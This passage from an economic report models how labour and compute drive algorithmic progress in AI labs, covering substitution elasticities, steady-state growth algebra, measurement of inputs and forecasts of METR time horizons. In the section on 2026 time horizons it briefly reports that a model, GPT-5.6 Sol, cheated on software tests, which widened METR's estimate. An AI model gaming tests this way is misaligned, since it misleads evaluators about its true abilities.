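The standard errors allow for correlation between a lab's years, which is sensible, but standard errors of this type are often too small when there are only four labs. The paper lists 25 lab-years of coverage but reports 27 observations, and it doesn't explain the difference.

Prices may also respond to the labs. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a general improvement in research skills that raises wages and also lets each researcher use more compute. The data would then look like substitution even if labs weren't responding to prices. They therefore use local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, a variable that should affect a lab's wage bill without affecting how research works. The estimates barely change. But wages, chip performance and training runs have all trended upward for a decade, so local wages may partly reflect the passage of time.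 For the frontier version, the instrument's strength is also 9.9, just below the commonly recommended 10.

The regression also treats all researchers as alike. If labs hired better people as wages rose, part of the measured wage increase pays for quality. This would tend to pull both estimates towards 1, so it can't explain the gap between them. The assumption does limit how far either estimate applies to AI researchers, because they might think faster or better than any human a lab could hire, and the data contain no labour of that kind.

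Finally, if σ falls as labour grows, AI researchers could speed up progress for a while before a shortage of experiments slowed it again, and we could not predict that slowdown from the labs' past purchases.

### What researchers report

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies thinking 30 times as fast. Their companies would have 900 times the labour, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. Most named the running time of experiments as the main limit. They guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster.

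With the illustrative values used so far (s = 1/3, λ = 0.6), 900 times the labour makes new ideas arrive 1.3 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 3.9 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas, and 17 times as fast if σ is 2. The interviews therefore count against strong complementarity but are consistent with nearly everything else.

Their comments on small experiments are more useful than the range. Writing the code, rather than running it, usually limits small experiments, so extra labour would allow many more of them. But some methods work only at scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 but works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. The researchers disagreed about whether better judgement could make up for missing compute. One thought noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose experiments. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the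 value, so AI researchers might gain a lot by picking more of the best ones.

The history of successful methods also suggests that researchers can achieve a lot with small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites an analysis by Barnett of the innovations in two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with computing capacity equivalent to fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that AI companies use by the thousand. But this figure covers only ideas that succeeded. The same work notes reports from industry that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly, so discovering ideas may take little compute even if finding out which ones scale takes a lot.

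*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a much larger survey, which asked AI researchers how much less progress the field would have made over the past decade with only half as much of various inputs. They expected the greatest loss from halving the fall in the cost of computing and the smallest from halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms, though the differences were modest. This fits an equation in which compute has the larger exponent, but we can learn little about σ from a twofold change. An unusual number of respondents answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

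### The case that compute binds less than in other industries

Davidson starts from estimates for the wider economy, which put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15 (a σ between 0.45 and 0.87). With equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour could then speed up software progress by about 2 to 100 times. He thinks AI research is less constrained than these estimates suggest.

Most estimates of substitution between inputs measure what happens within about a year, and longer-run estimates find easier substitution. Jones has suggested that producers need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, which would leave little time for a bottleneck to matter.

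Another objection is that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a forecast about AI researchers requires them to hold over a range thousands of times wider. It is a strong one, but it applies as much to more optimistic estimates as to the pessimistic ones.

He also points out that the economic estimates cover the effect of adding workers, not of having better ones. He cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. If that is right, improvements in quality alone could speed up progress by more than a low ceiling calculated for quantity would allow.

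His last major argument is that AI has several routes to improvement, and only one needs to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers could extrapolate from small runs, improve the software that surrounds a model, or generate better training data. A CES function with σ below 1 assumes instead that the scarcest input limits overall progress.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, so compute would not slow progress much until AI labour was several orders of magnitude greater than human labour. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software improvements alone will raise effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold within a year. His argument relies partly on his judgement that a maximum speed-up below ten times is implausible, but a sceptic can reject that judgement.

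The labs' history does support him on one point. Compute per researcher has risen enormously. If σ were well below 1 with compute measured in raw units, the latest additions would have added almost nothing to progress, and labs would be unlikely to keep buying more. Someone who believes in a strong compute bottleneck therefore almost has to measure compute by the number of frontier-sized experiments it allows, which has grown much more slowly, if at all.

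### Tests that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the existing findings inconclusive and propose three ways to do better. The best would be for labs to randomise how much staff and experiment compute each team gets. This would stop prices and managers' expectations from distorting the comparison, but it would be expensive. A cheaper version would randomise AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

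Under any CES version, doubling both staff and compute raises progress by a factor of 2^λ whatever σ is, so the answer for doubling both gives λ. Comparing that answer with the answers for doubling each input alone then gives σ. With the illustrative values, doubling both raises progress by 52%. The gains from doubling staff alone and compute alone would compound to 42% if σ is 0.5, 52% under Cobb-Douglas, and 57% if σ is 2.

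A manager's guess will probably be off by more than ten percentage points, so the survey should also include questions about larger changes. The table shows how many times as fast ideas would arrive after tenfold increases, using the same illustrative values.

| Version | 10× staff | 10× experiment compute | 10× both | 10× both, and 10× larger training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
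| Experiment compute only | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Cobb-Douglas, raw compute | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| CES, raw compute, σ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| CES, raw compute, σ = 2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| CES, frontier-sized experiments, σ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The proposed survey lacks the last column, the only one that separates raw compute from frontier-sized experiments. Managers who hear "twice the compute" may or may not assume that their training runs would grow too, and their answers would depend heavily on which they assume. Researchers could address the same question with a randomised trial by repeating it as training runs grow. If the frontier count is right, a team with the same chips and staff should find that each added chip allows fewer useful experiments each year.

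Teams in one lab share results, so a team with few chips would benefit from what teams with more chips learned, and a trial would underestimate the value of compute. A trial of a few months would also miss any slower reorganisation of the kind Davidson expects. Randomising AI labour has an advantage over randomising people, because a lab could give one team a hundred times as much of it as another and observe the extreme case directly. But the result would apply to AI systems with the abilities of that year's models, and a team could run out of useful work for them because the models lacked judgement, even if the team had enough chips.

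## Deriving the steady rate of progress from growing inputs

When research effort grows at a constant rate, the rate of progress in Jones's equation approaches a constant, known as the steady state. A few lines of algebra give this rate, how quickly a lab approaches it, and what happens if one input stops growing.

### The steady-state formula

Let g_A, g_R, g_E and g_L be the continuous growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, research effort, experiment compute and labour, meaning the yearly change in each quantity's natural logarithm. A quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

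The growth-rate form of Jones's equation is

g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

Now take the growth rate of each side. The constant δ drops out, R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A:

growth rate of g_A = λ g_R − β g_A

Rising effort speeds progress up, and the depletion of easy ideas slows it down. The rate of progress is constant only when the two cancel:

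β g_A = λ g_R

With a Cobb-Douglas mix, effort grows at the weighted average (1−s) g_E + s g_L. Substituting this and dividing by β gives

g_A = (λ/β) × [(1−s) g_E + s g_L]

In the illustrative case, labour and experiment compute both triple every year, so effort triples too. Since λ and β are both 0.6, λ/β is 1 and efficiency also triples every year. If β were 1.2 instead, g_A would be half as large and efficiency would grow 1.7-fold a year.

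The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Cunningham and colleagues point out that on the steady path r equals g_A divided by g_R, so it can be estimated from those two growth rates. But λ and β can't be estimated separately from steady growth, because a lab with both at 0.2 would have the same steady history as one with both at 1.

The growth rate of research effort, g_R, is the average growth rate of the inputs, weighted by each input's share of research spending, even if the mix is not Cobb-Douglas. These weights are fixed under Cobb-Douglas, but under other CES functions they change when one input grows faster than another, so effort doesn't grow at a constant rate and there is no exact steady state until one input dominates.

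### Growth and levels

In the formula, the steady rate of progress depends on the growth rates of labour and compute but not on their amounts. Two labs whose inputs grow equally fast therefore make progress at the same steady rate, even if one has ten times as many chips.

The extra chips still matter, because they raise the level of A. Jones solves his equation and finds that the stock of ideas is proportional to R^(λ/β) on the steady path. In the illustrative case, ten times the experiment compute gives 4.6 times the research effort and therefore 4.6 times the efficiency, assuming the labs don't share ideas. This is a constant lead of about 17 months.

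A single doubling of experiment compute works the same way. New ideas arrive 32% faster at first, but the extra speed fades as the easy ideas run out sooner. The lab ends up 59% more efficient than it would otherwise have been, which puts it about five months ahead.

To raise the steady rate, a lab has to make its inputs grow faster. With a labour exponent of 1/3, if compute kept tripling every year, labour would have to grow 81-fold a year for efficiency to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold.

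### How quickly progress settles

The growth rate of g_A is λ g_R − β g_A, so

dg_A/dt = g_A (λ g_R − β g_A)

Close to the steady state, β g_A is almost equal to λ g_R, and the equation simplifies. The gap between g_A and its steady value shrinks at the rate λ g_R, which gives

half-life = ln 2 / (λ g_R)

Research effort doubles in a time of ln 2 / g_R, so the half-life is this doubling time divided by λ. In the illustrative case, effort doubles every 7.6 months, so the half-life is 7.6/0.6, or about 13 months. The depletion parameter β affects the steady rate of progress but not the half-life.

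This is an approximation for small gaps. An exact version uses the doubling time of A, ln 2 / g_A. The gap between the doubling time and its steady value halves every ln 2 / (λ g_R) years, however large the initial gap.

The chip industry approached its steady rate much more slowly. Its research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, doubling about once a decade, so the half-life was at least ten years for any λ up to 1. AI labs could reach their steady rate within a few years because their inputs grow so fast, but this depends on λ. If λ were 0.2, the half-life in the illustrative case would be more than three years, a large part of the history of any large language model developer.

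### A freeze in compute

If the illustrative lab can't get any more chips for experiments but its labour keeps tripling, effort grows at only a third of its old rate. In the new steady state, efficiency also grows at a third of its old rate, which is ln 3 / 3 = 0.37, or 1.44-fold a year. Effort now takes 23 months to double, so the half-life is 38 months.

| Year after the freeze | Growth of A during that year | Total growth of A since the freeze | Total growth if compute had kept tripling |
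|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 | 2.0-fold | 5.1-fold | 9-fold |
| 3 | 1.8-fold | 9.3-fold | 27-fold |
| 5 | 1.6-fold | 26-fold | 243-fold |
| 10 | 1.5-fold | 214-fold | 59,049-fold |

The growth rate falls faster at first than the half-life suggests, because it starts at three times its new steady value. Efficiency still grows 2.5-fold in the first year. Someone who judged the importance of compute from that year alone would badly underestimate it, because the effect on the level of A builds up over many years.

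If labour stopped growing instead and compute kept tripling, progress would settle at 2.1-fold a year, with a half-life of about 19 months.

These results depend on the Cobb-Douglas mix. If σ were 0.5, and labour and compute were equal at the time of the freeze, effort could never rise above 1.5 times its starting level, and progress would fade towards zero instead of settling at 1.44-fold.

The results also depend on counting compute in raw units. If progress depends instead on the number of frontier-sized experiments, g_E − g_T replaces g_E in the formula, where g_T is the growth rate of training compute. A lab whose experiment compute and training compute both triple each year can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before, so with the same λ and β its steady rate is already 1.44-fold a year. Freezing both kinds of compute would not slow its algorithmic progress, but its models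 would improve more slowly because its training runs would stop growing.

### Forecasting task lengths from compute

Whitfill and colleagues base their compute-only forecast on this steady state. They forecast METR's 50% time horizons, the task lengths that *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures by how long a human expert takes. These lengths doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

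Their argument has three steps. First, they assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective training compute, A × T, through some unknown function. Its growth rate is then

g_Y = γ (g_T + g_A)

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute.

Second, they leave labour out of research, which sets s to zero in the steady-state formula and gives g_A = (λ/β) g_E. If experiments and training runs take constant shares of a lab's compute, g_E and g_T are equal, and

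g_Y = γ (1 + λ/β) g_E

Third, they observe that OpenAI's compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates between 2018 and 2025. If g_Y, g_E and λ/β are constant, γ must be constant too. Time horizons therefore grow in proportion to compute.

The algebra is correct, but the causal claim comes from the assumptions. Two straight lines on a logarithmic chart don't show that one trend causes the other, and OpenAI's staff was growing over the same years. The claim about the future also requires γ to stay constant beyond the range of the data.

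#### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Developers trained the models in each family with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute. This holds A fixed, so only T can explain differences in time horizon within a family. If γ is constant, the models in each family should fall on a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the two lines should have the same slope.

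A regression on 30 data points fitted one slope, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for the constants. The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained its larger Llama models on the same amount of text as its smaller ones, which wastes compute. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

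This slope is also consistent with the OpenAI trends. Using a separate estimate of 0.95 for λ/β gives γ(1 + λ/β) = 0.89, so the time horizon should grow almost as fast as compute. In OpenAI's data the two grew at nearly the same rate.

But comparing AI models built with the same methods tests only half of the theory. It doesn't show whether compute drives the discovery of better methods, which is the more contested half. The data are also limited. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does. They call the evidence broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive.

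#### The projected delays

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that computing will keep getting cheaper at the past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

AI agents then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, they reach one-month tasks seven years later than on the trend. The delay is longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because models reach those milestones later, when compute is growing slowly.

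The delays could be even longer if γ falls as training runs grow. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, their model fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

The derivation ignores the time that progress takes to settle at its steady rate, because compute grows so fast that the half-life of this adjustment is "on the order of months". This omission works in the other direction. If compute doubles every seven months, the half-life is seven months when λ is 1 and about a year when λ is 0.6. If the growth rate of compute halves, the half-life doubles. Algorithmic progress would therefore keep some of its earlier pace for a year or two after a slowdown in compute growth, which would shorten the early delays somewhat.

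The largest uncertainty is the missing labour term, which rules out a software-only acceleration from the start.

### The forecast against the time horizons of 2026

Time horizons grew much faster in 2026 than the seven-month trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. This was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier, although METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours.

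Later measurements were even less precise. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's cheating.

METR added longer tasks for its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

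A working month is a little over four working weeks, so one-month tasks are about two doublings longer than one-week tasks. On the seven-month trend, models should reach one-week tasks about 14 months before one-month tasks, in late 2027 or 2028. Models reached one-week tasks at least a year earlier than that. If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach one-month tasks around the middle of 2027, well before both the trend's date of 2029 and the forecast's date of 2033.

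This tests the claim that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. If they do, a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of seven would require compute to grow about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The shorter doubling time doesn't refute the forecast of a slowdown, because the projected slowdown in compute hasn't started.

One explanation is still based mainly on compute. Developers first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning until it used as much compute as the first stage. This would be a one-time gain, worth less than a year of progress at the longer-term rate. Another post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 for a similar reason.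 The November figures don't yet show this slowdown.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) poses a more serious problem for the compute-only model. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, most of which it attributed to AI.

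If METR is right, AI labour was already speeding up research at one lab, and a model with s at zero can't represent that. The finding isn't conclusive, because METR's statement concerns training compute, while the model also depends on experiment compute. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The benchmark may also exaggerate how fast AI agents are improving at real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of OpenAI's research tasks that models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This weakens the case that progress has accelerated, but it doesn't make a forecast that Whitfill and colleagues made for METR's benchmark any more accurate.

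### Why AI output grew more slowly than compute

Over a longer period, the puzzle runs the other way. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the United States' stock of computing power doubled about every two years over several decades, while the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only every ten. They explain the gap with a Cobb-Douglas function:

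output = P × C^0.2 × L^0.8

where C is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant jobs, and P is a productivity constant. They didn't choose the exponents to fit the history of AI. Pay makes up about 80% of value added in the American research and development industry, which gives labour an exponent of 0.8 if firms choose their inputs efficiently.

If compute doubles every two years, it grows by half a doubling each year. Multiplying by compute's exponent of 0.2 gives a tenth of a doubling in output, so output doubles every ten years. This matches the record for papers and patents, but it assumes that the number of researchers stays constant. If that number grew by 3% a year, its exponent of 0.8 would add about 2.4% a year to output growth, on top of the 7% from compute. Research productivity would then have to fall for output to match the record, as it does when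 ideas get harder to find.

Their function has no term for past ideas, so it can't show such a fall directly. In Jones's steady state, the flow of ideas grows at the same rate as the stock, and the function corresponds to the steady-state formula with λ/β equal to 1 and s equal to 0.8.

The equation explains 93% of the variation in patents and 88% in papers, but this is a weak test because any two steadily growing series will look related. It fits machine-learning benchmarks less well. Douglas and Verstyuk's index of benchmark results doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers did.

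They suspect their measure of compute is the reason. It covers all computing in the United States, and they assume that AI's share stayed constant, which is almost certainly wrong. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They cite another estimate that the compute used to train leading models doubled every six months over that period. With an exponent of 0.2, this would make output double every two and a half years, close to the benchmark figure.

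Their exponent probably doesn't describe a frontier lab today, because pay seems to be a smaller share of an AI developer's costs. In a compute freeze, the illustrative lab's progress would settle at 2.4-fold a year with s at 0.8, compared with 1.44-fold with s at 1/3.

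## Measuring research inputs and algorithmic progress

The steady-state formula relates growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in labour and experiment compute. Applying it to real labs requires a growth rate and a weight for each input, and a separate estimate of how fast efficiency has grown. AI companies publish very little of this information, so most of the figures come from press reports, stock-market filings and outsiders' reconstructions.

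### Research labour

Epoch AI's *AI companies* is a public database of staff counts, revenue and computing costs, compiled mostly from company statements and press reports. Citing Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that total staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

Estimates for single companies vary more. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates from Epoch AI's counts that OpenAI's staff grows 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold, but its preferred rates are twofold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for DeepMind. Market-research firms often report more employees than the press does, and they don't publish their methods. Published rates for OpenAI range from the 1.6-fold that Whitfill and colleagues use to the 2.3-fold that *Efficiency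 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites.

Fast headcount growth can also reflect a small starting point. The Information reported that in one early year Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Tripling will be much harder for a company with thousands of staff.

The equation uses the number of researchers, but Epoch AI's staff figures aim to count all full-time permanent employees, including sales and support. For a company like Google, Epoch AI counts only the main AI division, so the figures for Google and OpenAI don't cover the same kinds of job. The figures also leave out part-time data contractors, whose work may improve models a great deal. Epoch AI's staff table has only 51 records across all companies.

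As with Whitfill and Wu's headcounts, this distorts growth only if researchers' share of staff changes, and the share may be falling. Epoch AI's study of job advertisements found that the increase in open roles was concentrated in technical jobs that help clients use AI. This is only weak evidence, because advertisements show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. If, for example, a lab's headcount grew 2.5-fold in a year while researchers fell from 50% to 40% of staff, the number of researchers would only double.

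### Experiments and final training runs

The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 comes from Epoch AI, which built it from two pieces.

The first is total spending. Press reports put OpenAI's costs for the year at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was an accounting charge that spread a larger bill over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the bill $2 billion and the total $5 billion. A three-year schedule would make the total $6 billion.

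The second piece is the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released around that time. GPT-4.5 accounted for most of it. Epoch AI estimates that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, and the top of all three gives $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of $5 billion. The exact split is uncertain, but final runs were almost certainly a minority of the spending.

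The way these accounts label costs probably also explains an earlier discrepancy. Whitfill and Wu, citing The Information, assumed that experiment compute was one-third of training compute. That ratio may have come from dividing $1 billion by $3 billion, which would treat everything OpenAI called "training" as a final run, although Epoch AI's reconstruction implies that most of it was not.

OpenAI might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the computation used to train each released model, converted it into chip-hours and then dollars, and compared the result with spending one quarter earlier. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's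 R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI.

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, though that is too low because the total still includes research on them. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally less on experiments, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

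These are shares of spending, while E in the equation is compute. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. If experiments account for 90% of spending but do half as many calculations per chip-hour as final runs, they account for about 82% of the calculations. "Experiments" also includes work such as generating synthetic data.

### Growth in compute

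Cunningham and colleagues base their growth rate for experiment compute on the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. They round this to threefold. The global stock is a loose stand-in for any one lab's compute, since most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier labs, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

Company spending on compute is a closer measure of research inputs, but much of it pays for serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after $433 million in all of 2023.

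Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, a 1.8-fold increase. For OpenAI's research compute to match the 3.3-fold growth in the world's chips, each dollar would have had to buy over 80% more compute than the year before, so 3.3-fold may be too high for OpenAI in that year. These spending figures also include final training runs, so they give the growth of E only if the split between final runs and other research compute stayed the same. Nobody outside the labs has that split for the same company in two different years.

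### AI systems that do research work

Until recently, modellers could ignore inference compute for research (K). But OpenAI reported in its July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

The share rose 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Its final level matters much more, but Cunningham and colleagues have no figure for it. A 100-fold rise in six months is a doubling every 27 days. Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis supports that speed, finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

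### Why spending shares give the exponents

To combine these inputs, the growth rate of each needs a weight. For a lab that buys research as cheaply as possible, the weight is the input's share of spending, and a few lines of algebra prove it. The lab pays w for a unit of labour and p for a unit of experiment compute. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research:

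(∂R/∂L) / w = (∂R/∂E) / p = 1/μ

Here ∂R/∂L is the extra effort from one more unit of labour, ∂R/∂E is the same for compute, and μ is the cost of one more unit of effort. Rearranging gives the lab's spending on each input:

wL = μ (∂R/∂L) L

pE = μ (∂R/∂E) E

If doubling both inputs doubles effort, then (∂R/∂L) L + (∂R/∂E) E equals R, a result known as Euler's theorem. Total spending is therefore μR, and dividing the first line by it gives

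wL / (wL + pE) = (∂R/∂L) × L/R

The left side is the share of spending that goes to staff, and the right side is the labour exponent s.

Suppose a lab spends $30 million on staff and $70 million on experiments. Adding 1% more staff would cost $0.3 million, or 0.3% of the budget. At the cheapest mix, spending 0.3% more produces 0.3% more research, whether the extra money goes to staff or experiments. So 1% more staff produces 0.3% more research, and s is 0.3.

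The argument fails if the lab can't buy as much of an input as it wants at the going price. If it can't get enough chips, its last dollar on chips adds more research than its last dollar on staff, so the compute share of spending is lower than compute's true exponent. AI developers have often been in this position.

The Chinese filings allow a rough estimate of s. Epoch AI lists $142 million of research and development compute and $48 million of staff costs for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, and $183 million and $72 million for Z.ai in the first half of 2025. If final runs are removed using Denain and Wu's percentages, staff account for about 30% of MiniMax's research spending and 31% of Z.ai's. Both shares are slightly too high because the staff costs include people who do no research. For Anthropic, Epoch AI could only give a combined figure for staff and all remaining costs,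 which was $2.9 billion in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion for research and development compute. Even if all $2.9 billion were pay, staff would account for 41% of the two combined.

These figures sit close to the one-third that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and well below the 0.67 that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI.

### A growth rate for research effort

With s at 0.3, staff growing 2.5-fold a year and experiment compute 3.3-fold, the growth rate of effort is the weighted average of the two:

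g_R = 0.3 × ln 2.5 + 0.7 × ln 3.3 = 0.27 + 0.84 = 1.11

Research effort therefore grows about threefold a year. The next table varies the two least certain numbers and keeps compute growth at 3.3-fold.

| Staff growth per year | Effort growth, s = 0.3 | Effort growth, s = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 3.0-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 3-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.1-fold |

The weights on the research inputs matter little when those inputs grow at similar rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both inputs triple, so their combined research input also triples. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts only staff and uses 2.4-fold growth.

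These measures leave out AI labour. Suppose coding inference rose from 0.05% to 5% of OpenAI's research spending over the six months. Weighting the 100-fold rise by the average of the two shares adds about 12% to research effort. If the share instead rose from 0.5% to 50%, the same method implies that this input alone more than tripled research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume the share is still small, and note that their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before coding agents mattered much. That assumption is reasonable for a study of the past, but estimating the growth of research effort in 2026 requires data on coding inference's share of spending.

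A Cobb-Douglas function has fixed exponents, so it can't represent a share that rises 100-fold. It can describe staff and experiments over a few years, but not the arrival of AI researchers.

### Deflating the budget

The other way to measure effort starts from total research spending and removes changes in price. Spending is price times quantity, so its growth rate is the sum of the two, with each input weighted by its share of spending:

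g_R = g_spend − g_prices

Suppose a lab's research budget grows 2.5-fold in a year, 30% of it goes to staff, wages rise 10% and compute gets 30% cheaper. The log of the input price index changes by 0.3 × ln 1.1 + 0.7 × ln 0.7, or −0.22. Log effort grows by 0.92 + 0.22 = 1.14, so effort grows about 3.1-fold. Dividing the whole budget by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did for the chip industry, would give growth of only 2.3-fold.

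This method needs a budget for several years and a price index that suits AI research, but no count of researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues found neither the budget nor the index, and suggest that labs publish both. Even then, wages would be hard to adjust for inflation. If a lab pays 50% more because it has hired better researchers, treating the whole rise as inflation would leave out a real increase in research labour.

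### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Nobody observes A directly, so researchers usually measure how much better models have become, subtract the improvement that extra training compute explains, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Economists measure productivity the same way, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. Any error in the compute figures causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain.

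The most quoted estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in pretraining, the text-prediction stage, halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, which people often round to threefold. The 95% range for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 6.4-fold.

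Whitfill and colleagues instead use METR's time horizons to estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. Their equation is g_Y = γ (g_T + g_A), where g_Y, g_T and g_A are the growth rates of time horizons, training compute and algorithms. Time horizons that double every seven months grow at a rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by a γ of 0.45, the slope they found for the Llama and Qwen models, gives 2.64 for training compute and algorithms together. If training compute grew fourfold a year, a rate of 1.39, algorithms account for the remaining 1.25, or 3.5-fold. If training compute grew fivefold, the estimate for algorithms falls to 2.8-fold.

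The method is very sensitive to the trend in time horizons. With the 3.6-month doubling time reported in late 2026, it implies progress of about 40-fold a year. Efficiency may have grown that fast, but it is more likely that γ changed, for instance because developers began training models intensively on the kind of task that METR tests.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite a February 2026 estimate of tenfold a year, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Like the 3.5-fold figure, it covers the entire process of building a model, not just pretraining. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives the highest range, 16- to 60-fold a year. Its estimate is for catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a level of capability that an earlier model reached.

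| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute for fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
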